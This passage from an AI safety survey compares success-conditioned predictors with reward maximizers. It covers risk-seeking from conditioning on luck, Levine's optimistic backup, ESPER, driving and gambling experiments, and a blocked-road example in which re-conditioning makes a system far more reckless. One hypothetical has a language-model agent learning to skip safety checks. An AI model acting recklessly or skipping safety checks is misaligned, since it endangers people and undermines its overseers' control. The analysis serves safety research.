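*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* distinguishes three meanings of "conditioning on high reward". The table's rules include two of them, a fixed target and a weight that grows exponentially with reward. The third is a percentile of the rewards seen so far. In the first game, only 2.5% of runs hit the jackpot, so the other half of the top 5% has to come from safe runs. A predictor conditioned on this seemingly moderate target would gamble half the time, which is no better than the prior. Conditioning on the top half would lower the gambling rate to 5%, and conditioning on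 the top 2% would raise it to 100%.

### Why exponential weighting pays for variance

Exponential weighting gives the gamble 99.8% and KL-penalised maximization gives it 19%, even though the two methods look similar. The difference comes from the order in which they average and exponentiate.

Exponential conditioning treats a run with return $R$ as a success with probability proportional to $\exp(R/b)$, where a smaller $b$ means stronger selection. Averaging over chance gives

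$$\pi_{\exp}(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{R/b} \mid a\right]$$

A maximizer with a KL penalty of strength $b$ instead looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] \;-\; b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

To solve this, define

$$\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{\mathbb{E}[R \mid a]/b}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that $\mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$ equals $b \log(\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(a)/\pi_0(a)) + b \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into $b \log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{KL}})$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

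So exponential conditioning averages the exponentials, while the penalised maximizer exponentiates the average. An exponential curve bends upward, so the average of the exponentials is always at least as large, and the gap widens as the returns spread out. Converting the exponential weight back into units of return makes the gap visible:

$$b \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{R/b} \mid a\right] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)}{2b} + \dots$$

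For a normal distribution, the formula has no further terms and is exact. Exponential conditioning is therefore the same as KL-penalised maximization with a bonus for variance. For example, suppose two actions have the same average return, but one has a fixed return and the other's is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. With $b = 1$, the variable action gets a bonus of 2, which makes it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times more favoured relative to the prior than the fixed one. The penalised maximizer without the bonus has no preference between them.

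When returns are lopsided, as they are with rare jackpots, the appetite for risk depends on more than variance. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) cautions that exponential utility need not be close to a weighted sum of mean and variance. In the first game, the variance formula implies that exponential conditioning should favour the gamble only when $b$ is below about 2, but the exact threshold is about 4.3.

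The two rules differ most under strong selection. As $b$ shrinks toward zero, the penalised maximizer becomes a plain maximizer and picks the action with the best average result, while exponential conditioning picks the action with the best possible result, however unlikely. As $b$ grows, both approach the prior.

*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) places both rules on a single scale. It measures the distance between a policy's runs and the ideal "successful" runs using a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter, $\eta$. As $\eta$ approaches −1, the best policy becomes the exact conditioned one, which the paper proves is risk-seeking. At zero it is the ordinary penalised maximizer, and positive values give policies that avoid risk. With $\eta = 1$, the gamble's share in the first game would be about 12%, and raising the jackpot to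 100 would leave it practically unchanged. An engineer can therefore use the mathematics of inference to get a cautious policy, but only by moving away from exact conditioning.

### Where there is no chance, the difference disappears

If the action fully determines the return, there is nothing to average over, so the exponential of the average equals the average of the exponentials and the two policies are identical. Similarly, Ito and Kashima prove that for tasks with many steps in a deterministic environment, every value of $\eta$ they consider gives the same policy.

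Plain text generation is the most important case. A reward model (a program that scores text) gives each complete answer from a language model a fixed score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that finding the best policy under a KL penalty is then equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to whole texts, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This common form of reinforcement learning therefore has the same ideal result as conditioning a predictor.

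Bayes' rule also covers yes-or-no conditions. If a dialogue system must never swear, the designer can assign zero probability to every text with a swear word and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. The designer can sample from exactly this distribution by generating answers and discarding any that contain a swear word.

Korbak and colleagues contrast this with plain reward maximization, which does nothing to preserve variety. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy produces that text every time. They point out that this would happen even if the reward perfectly captured human preferences, and that researchers have observed a loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarization and story generation. Even when outcomes involve no chance, the maximizer settles on a single output, while the predictor and the penalised maximizer still produce varied ones.

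The equivalence holds for the ideal policy, and real training may stop well short of it. Hubinger and colleagues describe such results as only suggestive of what happens in practice. They note that stopping training early often has much the same effect as an explicit penalty, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to early stopping. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

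It also covers less of current practice than it did in 2022. When a model searches the web, runs code on a shared server or negotiates with a customer, the outcome depends partly on things the model doesn't control. Even a single answer involves chance if the score comes from a person whose ratings vary from day to day. Conditioning on the rating received would then favour answers that divide opinion, while maximizing the average rating would not.

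Chance also makes the training examples less useful. In a deterministic task, the successful runs contain exactly the situations a model will meet when it acts the same way. Russo points out that when chance is involved, successful runs contain "lucky draws" as well as good choices, and the trained model can copy only the choices. Russo bounds the effect of imperfect training on the success rate by $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the model's remaining prediction error and $M$ measures the mismatch between the situations in successful runs and those the new policy encounters. $M$ is 1 for text generation, but it can be much larger when luck matters. Successful runs rarely include bad luck, so the model has few examples of how to recover from it.

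### Levine's optimistic backup

The longest-running discussion of this problem comes from a field that treats decisions as statistical inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the standard version. The model adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of a task, marking whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is proportional to the exponential of the step's reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal gives each run a probability proportional to its probability before conditioning times the exponential of its total reward.

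To get a policy from this, an algorithm works backward from the end of the task. In each situation it calculates the probability that everything from there on will count as optimal. The logarithm of that probability acts as a value. Write $V(s)$ for the value of being in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ there. In a deterministic world, the calculation is the familiar one from reinforcement learning: the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. When chance decides the next situation $s'$, the calculation becomes

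$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

Researchers call this step a backup because it carries value back from later situations to earlier ones. An ordinary backup would use the average of $V(s')$, while this one roughly takes the maximum and subtracts a penalty for how unlikely that maximum is.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a situation worth 10 and otherwise leads to one worth −10. Its average value is −9.8, but the optimistic backup gives $10 - \log 100$, or about 5.4. If the bad situation were worth −1,000, the backup would still give about 5.4. Levine warns that an agent using these values may take extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward, with potentially disastrous results.

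Levine attributes this to exact inference, which treats the environment as if the agent could change the odds of each chance event, subject to a penalty that depends on how far it moves them. In the safe-or-gamble example with $b = 1$, the penalty for making a 5% jackpot nearly certain is $\log 20$, or about 3. The gamble then has a net value of about 7, compared with 1 for the safe action. The gamble hits the jackpot in 99.97% of runs under the model conditioned on success, but only 5% of the time when a real agent copies the choice.

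The repair is to take this imaginary control away. Levine restricts the search to distributions in which the environment follows its true odds and only the policy can change, and then finds the one closest to the ideal successful runs. Statisticians call this structured variational inference. The backup becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

which uses the ordinary average over chance. The gamble is worth −0.45 again, and its share falls from 99.8% to 19%.

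This works, but it turns the predictor into a KL-penalised maximizer, or one with a bonus for randomness if the prior is uniform. Instead of predicting what people usually did before things went well, the repaired system has to estimate the average consequences of each action under the true odds, which success conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary. The repair therefore supports the worry about luck, and it also suggests that part of the remedy is to evaluate actions as a maximizer does.

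Designers can introduce the same optimism without noticing. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* includes a proof that exponential weighting and a KL penalty give the same policy, but the proof treats a run as a sequence of actions and leaves out the environment. The post then sketches a step-by-step version that weights each action by its expected exponentiated reward. A commenter pointed out that this is nearly Levine's formula, and that the agent would act as if the best next state will always occur.

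In control engineering, *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) calls control by inference inherently risk-seeking and notes that it can favor runs that the real environment wouldn't produce. The paper's algorithm also becomes effectively more risk-seeking as the average cost falls, and therefore as the controller gets better at its task.

### When optimism is useful

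Rawat calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference rather than a feature. That is fair when the odds are known and fixed, but there is a good case for optimism when an agent is uncertain about something it can still learn.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) make the case with a very simple problem in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. One action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. Many other actions give slightly less than 1. The second action is worth 0 on average, so a system that chooses by average reward alone will neglect it. Yet trying it once loses at most 3 compared with the first action, and may reveal a way to get 1 more on every later turn.

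Their preferred method, K-learning, applies an exponential utility to the agent's own uncertainty. With a strength of 1, the unknown action gets a weight of $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2$, or about 3.8, compared with about 2.7 for the action that pays 1, so the agent tries the unknown action early. Its total shortfall compared with an agent that knew the answer is at most 2.2, and the lowest possible is 1.5. The repaired inference method's shortfall grows with the number of distracting actions. Results were similar in a harder task, a grid in which the only reward lies at the end of one exact sequence of moves.

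This is the same formula that makes the predictor gamble, but here one attempt reveals whether the unknown action returns 2 or −2, so an optimistic mistake happens only once. The jackpot gamble still succeeds only 5% of the time, even after a thousand attempts. A success-conditioned predictor has no obvious way to separate these cases, because its probabilities combine what it doesn't know with what nobody could know. Optimism is also useful only if the agent can survive a bad result and learn from it, which is a poor assumption for the actions that safety researchers fear most.

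### How high to set the bar

Designers who want to keep success conditioning have to choose a condition that doesn't reward luck. Russo proposes the proportional labelling in the table, which he calls a faithful reduction. Each run counts as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return, so a policy's success rate equals its average rescaled return. Exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, so with this labelling it never lowers the average return either. In the example, the gamble's share falls to 22% in the game where it is a bad bet and rises to 72% in the game where it is a good one.

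Faithful labels are weak, however, and practitioners usually keep only the runs above some threshold. Russo treats the threshold as a proxy for the true return and derives its effect in a given situation:

$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}} \times \mathrm{Corr}(Q, \tilde{Q})$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the action-influence, which measures how strongly success depends on the choice of action, and $Q$ is each action's chance of success. Tildes mark the same quantities under the proxy. The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions, and the correlation measures whether it ranks them correctly.

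In the game with a jackpot of 10, the action-influence is 0.32 for faithful labels, 0.82 when success means a return of at least 1, and 1 when it means a return of at least 5. With only two equally common actions, the correlation must be 1 or −1. The lower threshold separates the actions more sharply than faithful labels do and still ranks the safe one first, so its gain is 1.59 times as large. The higher threshold separates them even more sharply but ranks the risky one first, so it produces a loss 1.76 times the size of the gain from faithful labels.

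Russo illustrates the trade-off with a gambling machine with 100 levers. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, but mostly give results near 0 or near 1. The other has an average reward of 0.9 and rarely gives results far from it. The prior gives every lever equal probability. Moderate to high thresholds for success work much better than faithful labels, because the good lever clears them reliably and the others mostly don't. Above a certain threshold, the advantage reverses and conditioning favors the volatile levers.

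Raising the success threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 reverses the effect of conditioning. The good lever clears 0.8 on about 92% of pulls, and a typical volatile lever on about 30%. Conditioning on that threshold raises the good lever's share from 1% to about 3%, compared with 1.8% for faithful labels. At 0.99, the good lever succeeds on only 1.5% of pulls, a typical volatile lever on 6%, and the most volatile on about 14%. Conditioning then cuts the good lever's share to about 0.2%, which makes the policy worse than the one it started from.

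An ambitious target is therefore a mistake only when it exceeds what good actions can reliably deliver. A designer cannot find that limit from the best recorded results alone, because a record of 0.99 could come from either skill or luck. The designer needs to know the average result of each action, or at least the spread of results behind each record.

The reversal also makes Russo's diagnostic, which checks how far the policy has moved, less useful. A large move means a large improvement only if the labels are faithful. With a threshold, the size of the move equals the proxy's action-influence, regardless of how the true return changes. In the safe-or-gamble example, the policy moves furthest when conditioned on a return of at least 5, which is also when conditioning does the most damage.

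## What experiments with games of chance show

Trained networks only approximate the formulas for success conditioning, so experiments are needed to find out whether they gamble. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built the best-known test, a game with three actions. The sure action always returns 1. The smaller gamble returns 1 half the time, but its losses lower its average to −2.5. The larger gamble averages −5 and never returns exactly 1. The training data come from a player who picks actions at random.

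Out of 300 plays, 100 of each action, 150 end with a return of 1: all 100 plays of the sure action and 50 of the smaller gamble. A predictor conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the smaller gamble a third of the time, and its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The predictor could have received a return of 1 every time. More data would not help, because even exact conditioning gives an average return of −0.17. A larger sample only lets a network estimate the one-third probability of gambling more precisely. Conditioning on a return of 1 excludes the losing plays, which would show that the gamble is a bad idea. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 random plays, its best average return for any target was −0.02.

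However, this predictor takes the smaller gamble only as often as the player it learned from, a third of the time. That player averaged about −2.17 because another third of the plays went to the larger gamble, which the predictor never takes. In this game, conditioning fails to remove a bad habit, which is a milder fault than creating one.

### Goals that don't depend on luck

Paster and colleagues also worked out which goals a predictor can reach reliably. They call a goal consistently achievable if a policy conditioned on it reaches it every time. For an exact predictor, they prove that a goal has this property only if learning that a run reached it reveals nothing about the chance events along the way:

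$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, \text{goal reached})$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, $a_t$ is the next action and $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation. In the gambling game, a return of 1 fails the test, because if a gambler finished with 1, the gamble must have paid off. The goal "took the sure action" passes. The condition is also sufficient, so any goal that passes and sometimes occurs in the data is consistently achievable.

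An earlier version of the theorem allowed the policy to depend only on the current situation. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample, and the corrected version requires a policy that uses the full history of the run.

Plain text generation involves no outside chance, so it passes the test for every goal that depends only on the text. Language-model agents can fail it. Suppose an agent runs its safety checks on half of its jobs, all of which end well, and skips them on the other half, of which only half end well. If developers train only on the jobs that ended well, an agent that learns perfectly from them will skip the checks a third of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the gambling game, and collecting more jobs would not change the result.

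The theorem suggests a repair, which is to replace the return with something that luck cannot affect. Paster and colleagues call their version ESPER. It works in three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Training rewards it if the cluster label helps to predict the player's actions, and penalizes it if the label helps a second network predict what the environment does next. The clusters should then reflect how the player behaved and not how lucky the player was.
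2. The method averages the returns within each cluster.
3. It trains a policy to predict actions from the current situation and the cluster's average return.

In the gambling game, each ideal cluster contains one action, and the clusters' averages are 1, −2.5 and −5. Asking for an average of 1 then produces only the sure action.

The comparison also included Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method, which estimates each action's average return and favors actions with high estimates. Of the methods tested, CQL is closest to an expected-return maximizer, but it lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1.

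| Game | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that, with a probability of 20%, it fails to block the rightmost column. The player can guarantee a win by playing well to the end, or can rush four pieces into the rightmost column and hope the opponent doesn't block it. Half of the training games came from a strong player and half from one that always rushed.

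Return conditioning beat CQL here, which counts against the expectation that a value-based method does better whenever luck is involved. The result may be unreliable, because the paper's text puts return conditioning at no more than 0.2 in Connect Four, which contradicts its table. A rough calculation supports the table's higher figure. If the strong player always won and the rush won one time in five and otherwise lost, a sixth of the winning games would be rushes, and an exact predictor would score about 0.73. Either way, return conditioning's win over CQL depends on using a transformer, since a simpler network scored 0.24.

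Return conditioning fails differently in the puzzle game 2048, where its play is mediocre but not reckless. New tiles appear at random, and the player scores 1 for building a tile worth 128 and 0 otherwise, so winning is the real goal and Russo's guarantee applies. The data mix games by an expert program with games by a random one, which sometimes wins through luck. Return conditioning imitated the winning games of both programs and won about 57% of the time. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million frames made no difference. ESPER separated the two styles of play, and an operator could set it to win anywhere from 30% to 80% of its games.

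### When conditioning makes a system more reckless

A driving test by Villaflor and colleagues gives clearer evidence that conditioning can create recklessness. A car follows another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds away. The car behind cannot tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance covered and loses 100 for a crash. The training data come from controllers that range from timid to aggressive, some of which crash.

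| Policy | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Conditioned on the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Conditioned on the best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Conditioned on a hand-tuned return | 73.4 | 100% |
| Separate models of the driver and the world | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

The second policy crashed every time the leading car braked. The highest returns in the data came from trips on which the road ahead cleared, so the model drove as if the road would always clear. Imitating the same drivers produced no crashes, so here conditioning on a high return caused them. Lowering the target to the best controller's average return removed the crashes, but the car then failed to take full advantage of a clear road. Villaflor and colleagues could tune the target by hand, but they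 found the best value quite arbitrary and doubted that anyone could guess it for a more complicated task.

Their fix trains one model of the driver and another of everything else on the road. The system then pairs each driving style with each predicted traffic behaviour, and picks the style whose worst outcome is best. This is more cautious than maximizing the average return, because a bad outcome counts in full however unlikely it is, as long as the model predicts it.

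Results in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, were mixed. On routes through an unfamiliar town with dense traffic, the policy conditioned on the highest return completed 92% of its trips, compared with 95.3% for plain imitation, though its rate varied by about seven percentage points between training runs. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a value-based method, completed 99%, the most of any learned policy. On a harder set of city and motorway routes, the policy conditioned on the highest return had 1.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.6 for imitation and 2.1 for IQL. So an extreme target does not always produce aggressive driving. It seems to have done so in the braking test because good luck was common in the data and a single aggressive choice was enough to exploit it.

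### When conditioning finds good policies

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a bound that helps to explain this mixed record. Let $H$ be the number of steps in a run, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that chance changes the result of a step, and $\alpha$ the smallest probability, over the possible starting situations, that a recorded run achieves the target return. If the operator also reduces the target by each reward received, then

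$$\text{target return} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Suppose a task has 10 steps and chance interferes with one step in 10,000. If a tenth of the recorded runs reach the target, the policy falls short of it by at most 0.12 out of a possible 10. If only one run in 1,000 reaches it, the bound rises to just over 10, so it no longer guarantees anything. The factor $1/\alpha$ affects this bound much as $1/r$, the inverse of the base success rate, affects the ceiling on harm. Asking for rarer outcomes weakens both guarantees, and in this one it also magnifies the effect of any luck.

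Choosing a better target solves the problem only sometimes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two levers that pay either 1 or 0. Suppose the good lever pays out 90% of the time but accounts for only 10% of the recorded pulls, while the bad lever pays out 10% of the time and accounts for the rest. Each lever then supplies the same number of wins, so a predictor conditioned on a win chooses each lever half the time. It wins 50% of its games, compared with 18% in the data and 90% for always pulling the good lever. No better target is available, because the only other possible return is 0. Yang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 pulls from machines like this one, and the return-conditioned policies were indeed equally likely to pull either lever.

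Return-conditioned models can also fail for reasons unrelated to chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a simulated point that had to move across a plane to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. The recorded runs were random walks, which almost always spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so hardly any had a positive return. Return conditioning never learned to earn a positive return. Value-based methods can learn from individual steps and combine good parts of different runs, but a return-conditioned model generally needs to see whole runs that went well. Setting a target above the best recorded return does not solve this. According to *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), performance tracks the target up to roughly the best return in the data and then drops sharply.

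Value-based methods can also fail, because they can rely on bad estimates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return conditioning beat a simple value-based method, which was highly unstable, on the Pen task with only 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 demonstrations, the value-based methods recovered.

In a pricing simulation that Rawat published in 2026, return-conditioned models did well even though demand was random. A shop has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods and chooses one of ten prices each period. Seven methods learned from 500 recorded sales seasons in which the seller already priced sensibly. The two return-conditioned models earned 97.0% and 96.3% of the best possible average, and plain imitation earned 96.8%. CQL earned 92.6%, and a value-based method with no built-in caution earned 24.7%.

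The worst performer of the seven is also the closest to a pure maximizer. Because it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it favours actions it has overestimated, which tend to be rare in the data. Each round of learning then builds on the errors of the last. Success-conditioned predictors have a different flaw, which is that they treat lucky outcomes as the result of good actions. CQL avoids most of the damage from overestimation by lowering its estimates for rare actions, much as a predictor's prior makes it less likely to choose them.

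Two features of the simulation favoured return conditioning. The target was close to what the best policy earns on average, so reaching it did not require luck. The recorded seller was also good, which left little to improve, and conditioning did no better than imitation within the margin of error. When Rawat made the seller's prices almost random, the return-conditioned models fell to 86%, while CQL stayed near 92%. Imitation, which does not condition on return, stayed at 95% or above.

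### What repeated selection optimizes

Developers often condition more than once, by collecting new runs from the improved policy and filtering them again. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) showed that the result depends on how many goals the system is learning at once.

With a single goal and exact updates, repeated success conditioning leads to the policy that maximizes the chance of success. For the drivers who want to reach the airport on time, each round multiplies a road's share of trips by its success rate and rescales, so the coast road slowly gains on the motorway. It becomes the most common choice after 23 rounds and takes about 99% of trips after 60, when the success-conditioned predictor is practically the same as the maximizer. Each round limits how much any action's probability can grow, but these limits multiply across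 rounds, so the policy gradually loses the caution that came from the original prior. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies how such updates converge.

With several goals, repeated training can make a policy worse even without luck. Many systems treat each run as an example of how to reach whatever outcome it reached. This pools the behaviour aimed at every goal before reweighting it for each one, and the pooling can undo the improvement from reweighting. In one small example with two goals, a single round lowered performance by 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues correct for this by comparing the conditioned policy with the pooled one. The correction improved results on a standard set of tasks by a median of 3%, but by 149% when they skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. The standard tasks may have been easy for the older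 method.

Repeated filtering was also used earlier, outside neural networks, in the cross-entropy method. This search procedure samples candidate solutions, scores them, keeps a top percentage, and samples new candidates that resemble the ones it kept. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) showed that when the scores are noisy, the procedure optimizes a quantile rather than the average. The quantile is the score that a solution equals or beats in a given share of attempts.

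In the safe-or-gamble example, where the gamble has a 5% chance of a jackpot, the percentage of results kept determines which option survives repeated selection. If the two options start with equal shares and the procedure keeps the top 10% of results each time, jackpots make up 2.5% of all results in the first round, so a quarter of the results kept are gambles. Each later round halves the gamble's share again, and it dies out. If the procedure instead keeps the top 4%, the gamble's share rises to 62.5%, then 78%, then 98%, and by the fourth round only gambles are left.

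The switch comes at 5%, the probability of the jackpot. As with a fixed threshold, larger prizes or losses would make no difference. Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the average instead.

### Averaging before selecting

ESPER averages over luck within each cluster before it selects behaviour with a high score. A quantilizer does the same when it ranks actions by expected utility, so ESPER-style conditioning moves a predictor back toward a quantilizer. The policy still copies recorded behaviour, but a lucky result no longer makes behaviour more likely to be copied. If the clusters are exact and a fraction $r$ of the recorded runs belong to clusters with the requested average, no behaviour becomes more than $1/r$ times as common as it was in the data.

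Yang and colleagues' method is even closer to a quantilizer. It learns a short code for each run's future behaviour, which works as a plan. Training prevents the code from carrying any information about future rewards or situations beyond what the history and the chosen action already reveal. To act, the system samples $K$ codes from the distribution it learned, estimates the average return of each, and follows the best. This selection can make a plan at most $K$ times as likely as it was under the learned distribution, so the method is roughly a quantilizer with $q = 1/K$.

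Their method takes a sure 10 over a 1% chance of 100. They also tested it on a simulated frozen lake, where a player trying to move one way may slip sideways. When 30% of the recorded moves were random, their method did about as well as a Decision Transformer. When 70% were random, their method still learned reasonable policies, while the Decision Transformer was barely better than plain imitation.

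These repairs remove the optimism about luck without making a system averse to gambling. ESPER does not distinguish a gamble from a sure thing with the same average return. Yang and colleagues point out that conditioning on that average may produce a blend of two very different behaviours. ESPER also ignores randomness in the rewards, and its clustering depends on a delicate balance between two networks trained against each other. Paster and colleagues found that it performed worse when the clusters still contained information about chance events.

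Luck can also inflate averages from small samples. If a cluster holds only ten plays of the 5% gamble, there is about a 9% chance that two or more win the jackpot, and two wins are enough to make the gamble look better than the safe action. A maximizer that relied on the same ten plays would make the same mistake, without a quantilizer's limit on how often it could choose the gamble.

### How bad the losses could get

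None of these experiments measures catastrophic harm. A player loses points or a board game, then starts again. The closest is the simulated car crash, which deducts 100 points and ends the trial.

There is a hint that the rankings might not hold if mistakes cost more. Rawat charged the shop $2 for each unsold item. With a charge of $10, every method earned only 48% to 53% of the best possible average, and the more sophisticated methods did no better than the rest.

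Rare disasters are harder still to test. If an action causes a disaster once in a million uses, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 recorded uses will not include one. CQL, ESPER and the method of Yang and colleagues would then calculate the action's average return as if the disaster could not happen. A success-conditioned predictor has a ceiling on its expected harm, which a maximizer lacks, and that ceiling covers even disasters that nobody has seen.

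## What happens when the system conditions again after each step

The ceiling on a success-conditioned predictor's expected harm applies when the system makes one choice or picks a whole course of action at the start. Few real systems work that way. A Decision Transformer receives its remaining target again before every action, and a language-model agent processes its instructions again for each word it produces. Each time, the system conditions on success from its current situation. If things have gone badly, success from there may be very rare under the behaviour prior, and conditioning on a very rare event can change behaviour enormously.

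### The blocked road

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A delivery van takes the same road every day. With probability 0.99, the road is clear and the delivery always succeeds. With probability 0.01, a fallen tree blocks the road, and the van can deliver only by driving along the pavement, which always works. The human drivers in the training data drove along the pavement once in every 10,000 times they met a tree. The other times, they turned back and the delivery failed.

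The base success rate is

$$r = 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.0001 = 0.990001$$

so the ceiling of $1/r$ allows any behaviour to become at most 1.01 times as common. Human drivers used the pavement on one trip in a million, and the ceiling suggests that the predictor will hardly differ from them.

On one trip in 100, the van meets a tree blocking the road, and the program conditions the predictor on success again. Every successful delivery from a blocked road went along the pavement, so the predictor takes the pavement with probability 1. It therefore drives on the pavement on one trip in 100, 10,000 times as often as the human drivers.

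| System | Pavement trips per million | Deliveries that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers (the behaviour prior) | 1 | 99.0001% |
| Predictor that conditions again at the tree | 10,000 | 100% |
| Maximizer paid only for success | 10,000 | 100% |
| Maximizer with a KL penalty of strength 1 | 2.7 | 99.0003% |
| Predictor that conditions once and commits | 1.01 | 99.0001% |

A maximizer that gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise behaves exactly like the predictor, so success conditioning is no safer here. The KL-penalised maximizer is far more cautious than either, because a reward of 1 is too small to justify such an unusual action.

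The maximizer is also easier to discourage. Suppose one pavement trip in 20 injures someone, and the designer subtracts 100 from the return for each injury. The average return from taking the pavement is then $1 - 5 = -4$, so the maximizer turns back. The designer of the predictor could redefine success as a delivery without injury, but the predictor would still choose the pavement at the tree, because 95% of pavement trips would succeed and turning back never would. It would make the same choice even if only one pavement trip in a thousand succeeded.

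### Luck in the predicted histories

The ceiling fails because it describes the successful histories that the model predicts, and the acting system goes through different ones. Russo separates two quantities that are easy to confuse: how often a situation occurs in the prior's successful runs, and how often it occurs when the success-conditioned policy acts. If $d(s)$ is how often the prior visits situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is its chance of success from there, the frequency in successful runs is

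$$d^{+}(s) = \frac{V(s)}{r}\,d(s)$$

The probability that the road was blocked, given that the trip succeeded, is $0.01 \times 0.0001 / 0.990001$, or about one in a million. The acting system can copy what successful drivers did, but it still meets a tree on one trip in a hundred, as often as anyone else.

This also means that the model's forecast of its own behaviour is wrong. A developer who generated a million successful trips from the model would expect to find about one along the pavement, but the deployed system would make 10,000 such trips in a million.

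A short calculation gives the ceiling that does hold. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the prior's chance of success after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A system that conditions at every step multiplies the prior probability of each action by $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. Over a history with $n$ actions these factors multiply, and regrouping them shows how much more likely the history becomes:

$$\frac{P_{\text{acting}}}{P_{\text{prior}}} = \frac{1}{V(s_1)} \times \prod_{t=1}^{n-1}\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)}{V(s_{t+1})} \times Q(s_n,a_n)$$

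The first term is the original ceiling, $1/r$, and the last is at most 1. Each middle term is the probability of success just before a chance event divided by the probability just after it. Without chance events, the middle terms all equal 1 and the original ceiling holds for the whole run, as it does when a language model writes a text on its own. An event that lowers the probability of success makes its term larger than 1. The tree cuts the van's probability of success from 0.990001 to 0.0001, a factor of about 9,900, and raises the ceiling by the same factor.

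Russo's guarantee still holds, because it applies only to the chance of success and not to the system's conduct. In every situation, exact conditioning either raises that chance or leaves it unchanged. At the tree, the chance rises from one in 10,000 to certainty, and overall it rises from 99.0001% to 100%.

The example exposes a gap in Russo's diagnostic, which measures how far the policy has moved. The policy changes greatly at the tree, where the chi-squared divergence is 9,999, but the tree contributes only 0.0101 to the overall measure because each situation is weighted by its frequency in successful runs. This figure accurately measures the relative gain in deliveries, but it gives little warning that the van's behaviour at trees has completely reversed. Russo recommends estimating the measure from a sample of successful runs. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of including no trees,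 in which case the estimate would be exactly zero. Comparing the old and new models on failed runs as well would reveal the change quickly, since almost every recorded run with a blocked road failed.

A trained network may not behave like the exact predictor at a tree. If it learned from 100,000 successful trips, there is about a 90% chance that none of them involved a tree, in which case its behaviour would depend on how it generalizes. A small network might do almost anything. A large language model with general knowledge of pavements could probably identify which action leads to a delivery, so greater general knowledge might bring its behaviour closer to the exact predictor's reckless choice.

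### Committing to one policy

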